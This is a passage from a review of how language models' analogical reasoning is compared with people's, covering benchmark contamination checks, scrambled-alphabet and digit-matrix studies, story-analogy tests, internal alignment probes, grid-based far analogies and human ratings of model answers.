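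No published study appears to have checked SCAR for contamination, meaning the presence of test material in a model's training data. Studies of other tests give some idea of the risk. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey that found contamination levels between 1% and 45% across widely used benchmarks, as well as evidence that models do better on tasks whose datasets came out before the models' training data was collected. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that GPT-4's performance fell steeply on medium and hard competition problems published after its training data ended. It also reports that larger models are more sensitive to contamination, so strong models could gain more from having seen SCAR than weak ones.

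*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the problem. In task contamination, the model has trained on many examples of the same kind of task and so has a well-practised routine for it. In test-data contamination, it has seen the test items themselves or close copies. For SCAR, task contamination would be practice at matching lists, and test-data contamination would be seeing the camera and eye lists with their answers.

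People know famous analogies as part of their ordinary knowledge, which complicates the test. All 22 of Turney's participants paired the sun with the nucleus, and many had probably learned that at school. If both the people and the model remember the analogy, the comparison is fair, but it tests memory rather than the ability to map structure.

The usual checks for memorisation work poorly on matching items. Developers often search the training data for long sequences of words that also occur in the test. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), this requires full access to the training data and can miss rephrased text. GPT-3's developers looked for shared sequences of 13 words, but the two lists in a typical SCAR item contain only about 11 words in total, because an analogy has about eight parts averaging 1.36 words each. Such a search could find a copied background description, but not a typical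 pair of lists.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a method called CoDeC that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to the words of a text. It compares the model's confidence in an item with and without other items from the same dataset in front of it:

change in confidence = confidence with other items shown − confidence without them

The extra items usually raise the model's confidence on unfamiliar data, because they show what the data looks like, but tend to lower it on memorised data by interfering with recall. The contamination score is the share of items for which confidence falls. Eight of Barakat and Kochmar's twelve models have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power could run this check on them. Running it on newly written analogies too would be wise, since a famous comparison may look memorised even if the model never saw SCAR.

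Doubtful entries in the answer key allow an easier check. If a model follows a questionable pairing, such as SCAR's pressure with "firepower", much more often than people who haven't seen the key, the answers may have been in its training data.

### New items and new names

The most direct control is to write new analogies after the models' training data ends and to keep them private until the test is over. They should cover the same subjects as the old ones and have the same mix of list lengths, which avoids the confusion of size with novelty in the GPT-3.5 comparison. New items may still be harder, so people have to solve both sets:

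excess drop = (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score)

If a model's accuracy falls from 78% on old analogies to 66% on new ones, and people's falls from 83% to 80%, the model's drop is 9 points larger. With 400 old analogies and 200 new ones, the model's 12-point drop alone has a standard error of about four points, so a much smaller difference between the two drops would be weak evidence that the model's drop is really larger.

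Renaming the parts of an analogy takes less work than writing a new one, but using synonyms may not be enough to rule out memorisation. *Beyond the Black Box* cites experiments in which training on masked or otherwise altered test examples raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field. A model that has seen "film" paired with "retina" may therefore still recognise the pair when "film" is replaced with "light-sensitive strip".

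Invented names are a stronger control. A tester could call the diaphragm a "dorin" and the aperture a "tavel", and state that the dorin surrounds the tavel and changes its size. If the sentences about the eye use different wording and don't give away the match, similar-looking words and remembered textbook analogies are of little help. This version doesn't test whether the model knows how a camera works, because the statements have to supply the relations. A model that does well with real names and badly with invented ones probably relied on familiar words, while the opposite pattern suggests gaps in its knowledge or misleading associations.

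People should take every version as well, because a control can be harder for reasons that have nothing to do with shortcuts.

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-only score | Match the lists by embeddings with Kuhn-Munkres, and score solvers separately on the analogies it fails | The model's score falls much more than people's on those analogies |
| Cross-mapped items | Write two versions with the same relations, one of them with a look-alike in the wrong role | The model loses more than people do, or scores below chance |
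| New items matched in size | Write them after the training data ends, with the same list lengths and subjects | The excess drop is at least twice its standard error |
| Renamed parts | Use invented names and state the relations | The model does well only with the familiar names |

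## Comparing models and people on altered and unfamiliar analogies

The human score on SCAR comes from only two people, and nobody appears to have published scores for altered versions of the test. For other analogy tasks, researchers have tested hundreds of people and changed the problems so that a model can't rely on having seen them before. But most of these tasks require applying a rule to new material, while SCAR only requires matching two lists, so their scores can't be converted into SCAR scores.

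### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

In a letter-string problem, the solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave problems like this to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. They also used word analogies, stories and digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with the last cell missing. GPT-3 matched or beat the students in most settings, and the researchers concluded that language models had gained a general ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them. In a replication of the same name, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) gave the same digit matrices to an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the reported effects.

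The scores are therefore fairly solid, but the conclusion is less so, because the ordinary alphabet appears very often in training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, scrambled the alphabet and also widened the step between letters from one to two. GPT-3 then did much worse than people on nearly every type of problem. Hodel and West tested people only to check that the new problems were reasonable, not to set a standard for GPT-3 to reach.

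Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of this experiment. They recruited 263 people online, paid them $7 each and gave them 14 letter-string problems. Some problems used the normal alphabet, some an alphabet with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, and some an alphabet of symbols. The prompt always included the alphabet in use. Many problems also had one to three complications, meaning further differences between the two strings, such as a longer target or a reversed order. The table gives the share of correct answers across all these alphabets, but the rows for two and three complications and GPT-3's score for one complication exclude the symbol alphabet.

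| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell, most steeply with symbols. On the harder problems, this difference shrank because both people and models did badly even with the ordinary alphabet. So the models did well on the simplest problems with the ordinary alphabet partly because it was familiar, though the drop in their scores doesn't show which step went wrong.

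Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that GPT-4 struggled with scrambled alphabets because solvers have to convert each letter into its position in the list, and language models are known to count poorly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the positions. They also tested 99 people on problems with a step of one letter and 97 others on problems with a step of two. Without code, GPT-4 did much worse than people, but with code it did about as well. The published error counts imply that GPT-4 with code got 40 of 60 one-step problems and 30 of 60 two-step problems (50%) right. People got 51.5% of the two-step problems right.

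On the two-step problems where the solver has to extend a sequence, GPT-4's errors support the counting explanation well. It got nine out of ten wrong, and in those nine it assumed a gap of one between letters instead of using code to measure it. In the tenth it measured the gap and answered correctly.

But the two GPT-4 conditions differed in more than access to code. The researchers told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer. GPT-4 with code could reason at length first, and when it would not commit to an answer, the researchers reran it until it did. The improvement could come from the code, the reasoning or both. Testing GPT-4 with reasoning but no code would have separated the two effects.

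Lewis and Mitchell also reject the premise that the problems require counting. A person who sees the alphabet printed above the problem can find the letter that follows "b" without knowing that "b" is the sixth letter. They had tested whether the models could do this too, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time in the altered alphabets and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. It could therefore find the letters needed for most one-step problems, but it still failed many of them. This weakens the counting explanation for those problems, though naming one neighbour is easier than keeping track of the neighbours of four or five letters at once.

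The results on digit matrices are harder to explain by counting. Lewis and Mitchell gave 301 people ten matrix problems each. In one version the blank could be in any cell, not just the last, and in another, symbols replaced the digits.

| Correct answers | Original matrices | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
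| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models beat people on the original matrices but fell far behind when the blank moved. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions, so it had understood the layout. A likely reason for the drop is that when the blank comes last, a model can answer by continuing the text, which is what language models are trained to do. Replacing the numbers with unfamiliar symbols barely lowered the models' accuracy, though it should have if they had simply remembered similar number grids. The models of 2023 seem to have had a real skill that depended heavily on how a problem was laid out.

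#### What newer models score

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* tests five models from 2026 on the scrambled-alphabet problems from Webb and colleagues' reply, with 600 problems per step size.

| Solver | Step of one letter | Step of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
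| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4 with code, 2024 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| People, 2024 | | 51.5% |

Four of the five newer models beat the human score on two-step problems, and GPT-5.4 nearly doubled it. Scrambling the alphabet no longer prevents the best models from solving the problems. The models may have seen the problems before, since the two-step problems have been online since 2023 and all 1,200 problems use the same scrambled alphabet. In 2024, Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 with code on a new alphabet and got nearly identical scores, which makes memorised answers less likely. Nobody has repeated that check on the 2026 models.

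The human score of 51.5% comes from marking that accepts only one answer per problem, although many problems allow more than one sensible rule. For example, when a string changes from x k l y w to x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters by the scrambled alphabet, but "swap the second letter with the fourth" describes the change equally well and gives a different answer for the next string. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 followed a valid alternative rule, as did about 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. If that human share also held for the two-step problems, people would have given a defensible answer about 70% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4 with code, counted the same way. Part of GPT-5.4's lead over people comes from guessing the intended rule more often.

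### From words to symbols

In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) built a task that can distinguish weak counting from weak handling of relations. They paid 194 students at Brown University, mostly undergraduates, $10 each. Every student answered four questions of one type and saw the correct answer after each. The models received the same questions, with the earlier questions and answers left in the prompt. This made the human and model tests more alike than in most studies of analogy.

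One of the two experiments, with 62 students, pairs words with strings of symbols according to features of the things the words name. "Horse" and "cat" go with four asterisks, "chicken" with two exclamation marks, and "ant" and "bee" with six exclamation marks. The solver has to give the symbols for "human". The number of symbols is the number of legs, and an asterisk marks a mammal, so the answer is two asterisks. The solver isn't told that legs matter and diet doesn't. Chalmers and colleagues had objected that the developers of the Structure-Mapping Engine made this kind of choice for it.

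| What determines the symbols | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One category, such as mammal or not | about 70% | about 70% |
| Two categories | about 40% | about 70% |
| A number, such as legs | about 60% | 20–30% |
| A number and a category | about 50% | 20–30% |

GPT-4 did significantly better than the students on problems with two categories and significantly worse whenever it had to produce the right number of symbols. It also failed to produce the right number in a separate check where the number had nothing to do with the word's meaning. This supports Webb and colleagues' point that a model can fail an analogy problem because it lacks some other skill. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did not differ significantly from the students on any of the four types.

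With 14 to 16 students per type, however, finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that there is none. For example, in the basic version of the other experiment, none of the three best models was significantly worse than the students, but the published regression results imply scores of roughly 89% for the students, 81% for Claude 3, and 79% for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. With 72 human answers, the study could easily have missed a real gap of that size.

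That experiment gave 132 students problems built from pairs of related words. For example, if "square" goes with three capital Cs, "rectangle" with three lowercase ones and "circle" with two capitals, then "oval" should go with two lowercase ones. Musker and colleagues then changed the problems in several ways.

- They added an irrelevant row, such as "pillow" with two unrelated letters. Students and all three models lost about 25 points each.
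- They listed the rows in a different order. Students did as well as before, but all three models did significantly worse than the students.
- They removed the words and left only the symbols. Students and GPT-4 got about 90% right, Claude 3 about 80% and Llama about 50%.
- They replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace". Students lost about 15 points compared with the basic version, Claude 3 about 50 and GPT-4 about 60.

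An irrelevant row didn't separate people from models, while reordering the rows and adding meaningless words did. GPT-4 could complete the symbols when no words were present, but it couldn't ignore words that carried no information. Trouble with counting doesn't explain this, since the symbols were the same with and without the words. Only 14 students saw the unrelated words (8 with the rows in the usual order and 6 with them reordered), but the gap is large enough that a bigger sample probably wouldn't reverse it.

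People have a related weakness. When only the last word was out of place, as in "square", "rectangle", "circle", "lime", students scored about 50 points lower than with the symbols alone. They apparently ignored the words when all of them were nonsense but relied on them when most made sense.

The version closest to sub-concept matching mixes several pairs of body parts and clothes. The list gives "torso" as V, "shirt" as V # V, "head" as M and "foot" as Z, and the solver has to complete "hat". This requires seeing that a hat relates to a head as a shirt does to a torso, which gives M # M. Someone who looked only at the symbols would be right about a quarter of the time. Students and Claude 3 both got about 70% right, while GPT-4 and Llama got about 35%. GPT-4 and Llama had matched Claude 3 on the basic problems, probably by completing the pattern of symbols without relying much on the words.

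### Equal scores on the same stories

People also did better than models in early tests with stories. StoryAnalogy, a dataset from 2023, has 360 questions that ask the solver to pick the analogous story from four options, one of which shares many nouns with the original but isn't analogous. AnaloBench followed in 2024 with short and long stories. On its one-sentence stories, GPT-4 was seven points behind people. Donvito and Lieto suspect that the true gap is larger, because models do much worse when they search the full bank of stories and there is no evidence that people would. But there is also no evidence that people would do as well on the full bank, which requires reading 200 stories. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* summarizes the story benchmarks as showing that models perform at a human level on near analogies but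 often do worse than random guessing on far ones.

Researchers have used a smaller set of stories more often. In 1993, Dedre Gentner and two colleagues published 18 problems in which the solver reads a story and picks the better analogy from two others. The two candidates share the same characters and events, but only one matches the causes in the first story. In one problem, a teacher burns down the principal's office in revenge for being refused a raise. In the correct match, a sailor blows up the captain's cabin because the captain refused him leave. In the wrong one, the sailor tries to blow up the cabin out of impatience, and the captain refuses him leave afterwards.

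Lewis and Mitchell gave 245 people six story-analogy problems each and paid them $6 plus $1 for each correct answer. GPT-4 got 86% right and people got 78%. GPT-4 answered all 18 problems correctly when the right story came first but only 13 when it came second, so testing only with the right story first would have missed its errors. People scored 78% in both orders.

Lewis and Mitchell had also noticed that the correct story often follows the original sentence by sentence, while the wrong one doesn't. When they reworded the correct stories to remove this parallel, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72% and people from 78% to 70%. These drops suggest that both relied on the parallel to some extent. The drops differ by about six points, with a standard error of nearly ten, so the results don't show which relied on it more.

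This parallel may also explain why embeddings alone scored 78% on the same 18 problems in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, compared with 84.7% for people. Inani, Kabra and two colleagues wrote a program that made the embeddings with BERT, an older language model, and chose the story whose embedding was closer to the original's. The human score comes from Webb and colleagues' replication of Gentner's experiment.

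For each problem, the researchers then compared the share of people who answered correctly with the program's margin, meaning how much closer the correct story's embedding was than the wrong one's. The correlation between the two was −0.032, so how hard a problem was for people had almost no relation to how close the program came to a mistake.

Similar totals like these can therefore diverge when the mix of problems changes. The model would do better relative to people on a set with more stories whose wording parallels the original, and worse if the stories were reworded. Similar overall accuracy predicts similar performance on other problems only if the model and people find the same kinds of problem hard.

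With only 18 problems, a measured correlation of −0.03 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.4. The human scores also partly reflect chance, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The researchers could have split the people into two random halves and correlated the halves' scores to see how high a correlation to expect from a program that had difficulty with exactly the same problems as people.

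The same study covers four newer models, each tested 100 times per problem with the order of the two stories balanced. With the second prompt, the model first wrote itself hints.

| Solver | Plain prompt | With its own hints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.7% | |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.3% | 74.7% |

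The gains from hints may be inflated. In the prompt for generating hints, as printed, the correct story is always Story A, and GPT-4 favoured whichever story came first. If the newer models have the same bias, their hints would have favoured the correct answer.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o and the larger Llama score close to people, but people could also answer that both stories were equally analogous, while the models had to pick one. The human score also depends on who took the test. GPT-4o did better than Lewis and Mitchell's participants, who got 78% on the same stories, but slightly worse than Webb and colleagues' participants.

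This similarity did not hold on individual problems, where only GPT-4o-mini, with the plain prompt, had a correlation with people significantly above zero (0.53). The larger Llama had the highest accuracy but the lowest correlations. The newer models did as well as people or better on most problems and much worse on a few. In one of those few, a mockingbird sings for a squirrel in the hope of getting seeds, and the squirrel refuses because the singing is terrible. In the correct match, a man brings his mother a souvenir in the hope of a loan, and she refuses because it is junk. The wrong match has the same events, but she refuses because she was angry about his idleness before he offered the souvenir.

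### Alignment inside the model

If total scores can't show whether a model lines up two stories as people do, researchers can look at the model's internal activity. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (November 2025) does this with three small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It examines whether anything like structural alignment happens at all, and it has no human sample.

For the stories, Lee, Song and colleagues used StoryAnalogy but kept only two options, the analogous story and the one that shares its nouns with the original. A model had to choose correctly in both orders to get credit. The researchers then compared the model's internal representations of the words, layer by layer. A word in one story and a word in the other form a mutual best match if each is the most similar to the other:

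alignment score = number of mutual best matches / number of words in the shorter story

The models' "words" are tokens, some of which are only parts of words. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When a model answered correctly, the original story aligned better with the analogous story than with the look-alike, most clearly in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the original story aligned better with the look-alike in most layers.

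This is the closest thing to a view of mapping inside a language model, and it fits Gentner's theory fairly well because mutual best matches are one-to-one. The evidence is still correlational, because the researchers didn't change the alignment to see whether the answer changed with it.

They also trained a simple classifier on the model's activity to tell analogous pairs of stories from look-alike pairs. Its accuracy averaged 82.9% in layers 20 to 30, which they take as a sign that the model represents analogical structure separately from word similarity. But the look-alikes share many nouns with the original story, while the analogous stories share few. A classifier that detected only shared nouns could therefore score well by labeling pairs with few of them as analogies. The alignment scores don't have this problem, because shared nouns should raise the look-alike's score.

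For four-term analogies, the researchers took items that a model got wrong and replaced the first word pair with one from an item that the model had solved. This corrected up to 38% of the failures. For the rest, they copied the model's representation of the second word into the position of "as", the word that links the two halves, and this corrected up to another 38%. So in many of the failures the model had the relation but didn't apply it to the second half. The second figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the combination of layers that worked best. The paper contrasts this with earlier psychological findings that people mostly struggle to find the relation and then apply it fairly easily.

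### Far analogies on grids

*ARCANA*, published in October 2026, tests analogies between everyday things and abstract grids. Each of its 200 tasks shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change that represents something familiar, and the solver has to draw the result for a new grid. In one task, teal cells are ice, red cells are hot water and blue cells are cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the amount of cold water at the end equals the total ice and hot water that went into it.

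Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, about eight per task, with one attempt at each task. They averaged 68.96% when answers with the right idea but a cell or two coloured wrongly counted as correct, and 58.35% when only exact answers counted. One of the benchmark's creators marked every answer from people and models by hand, so it is unknown how a second marker would have treated the small errors.

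| Solver | Attempts | Slips allowed | Exact answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, average | 1 | 69.0% | 58.4% |
| GPT 5.2 | 12 | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 43.1% | 29.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12 | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 8.6% | 7.2% |

A problem counts toward a model's total if any of twelve attempts was right. Those attempts came from two kinds of input (text only, or text with images), two prompts for each input and three runs of each prompt. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt would solve about 93% of the problems at least once in twelve independent attempts.

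Pooling twelve attempts favours the models, yet they still scored below people. A single attempt can't score higher than twelve pooled ones, so GPT 5.2 would have scored at most 51% on one try, and probably a good deal less. The results therefore reliably show that these four models do worse than people in this setup, but not by how much. The published gap for GPT 5.2 is 10 points with exact marking and 18 with slips allowed, and both figures understate the difference between one attempt by a student and one by the model. Pooling the students' attempts as well widens the gap a lot, since 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two students.

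The comparison can't support a claim about analogy alone, because a solver also has to work out the exact rule and draw the grid without mistakes. Students who named a sensible analogy often failed at one of these steps, and the association between a correct analogy and a correct answer was only moderate (0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Prior knowledge also matters. For example, one task encodes Kepler's second law, and only one of the six students who tried it solved it.

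The comparison also does not show what current models can do. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, which may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did so badly, and newer versions have replaced all four. On the pulley tasks, Gemini 3 Pro named the right analogy every time and solved 67%, while GPT 5.2 never named it and solved none. Recognising the analogy seems to have been the hard part of these tasks, and a model that recognises more analogies could improve quickly.

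### When people judge the answers

Most of the studies so far use human performance as the standard and find that models fall short of it or match it. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* tests whether models can exceed it. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues had six language models complete 846 four-term analogies with the last word missing, which people had already completed in an earlier study. They then recruited 390 people to rate the answers for a large share of these analogies, without an answer key. Raters judged on a seven-point scale how similar the relation in the second pair was to the relation in the first, and each completed analogy got eight to ten ratings.

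The raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to people's answers, by reliable but small margins. GPT-5-mini had the largest average advantage, 0.18 points, and the sixth model, Qwen3-32B, was level with people. Only models gave 1,869 of the rated answers, and 217 of these scored higher than the best human answer to the same problem. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to", models answered "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. Some of the 217 will have scored higher by luck, because with so few raters a rating can easily be half a point off.

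The average human answer scored lower mainly because people gave many more weak answers. The most common answer to a problem made up 64% of the human responses and 85% of the models' responses. When the researchers compared only the most common answers, no model was significantly better than people, and two were slightly worse. Part of the models' consistency also came from their settings, which prevented four of them from choosing very unlikely words.

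People as a group were therefore about as good as the best models, while a single person answering once was on average a little worse than all but one of them. Turney's colleagues showed the same pattern on his mapping problems. A model may beat the average person only because it avoids the careless mistakes that people make.

Still, the ratings show that a solver can score above the human average. Raters can recognise a completed analogy as better than any that the human sample produced. A matching test marked against a fixed key does not allow for such answers.
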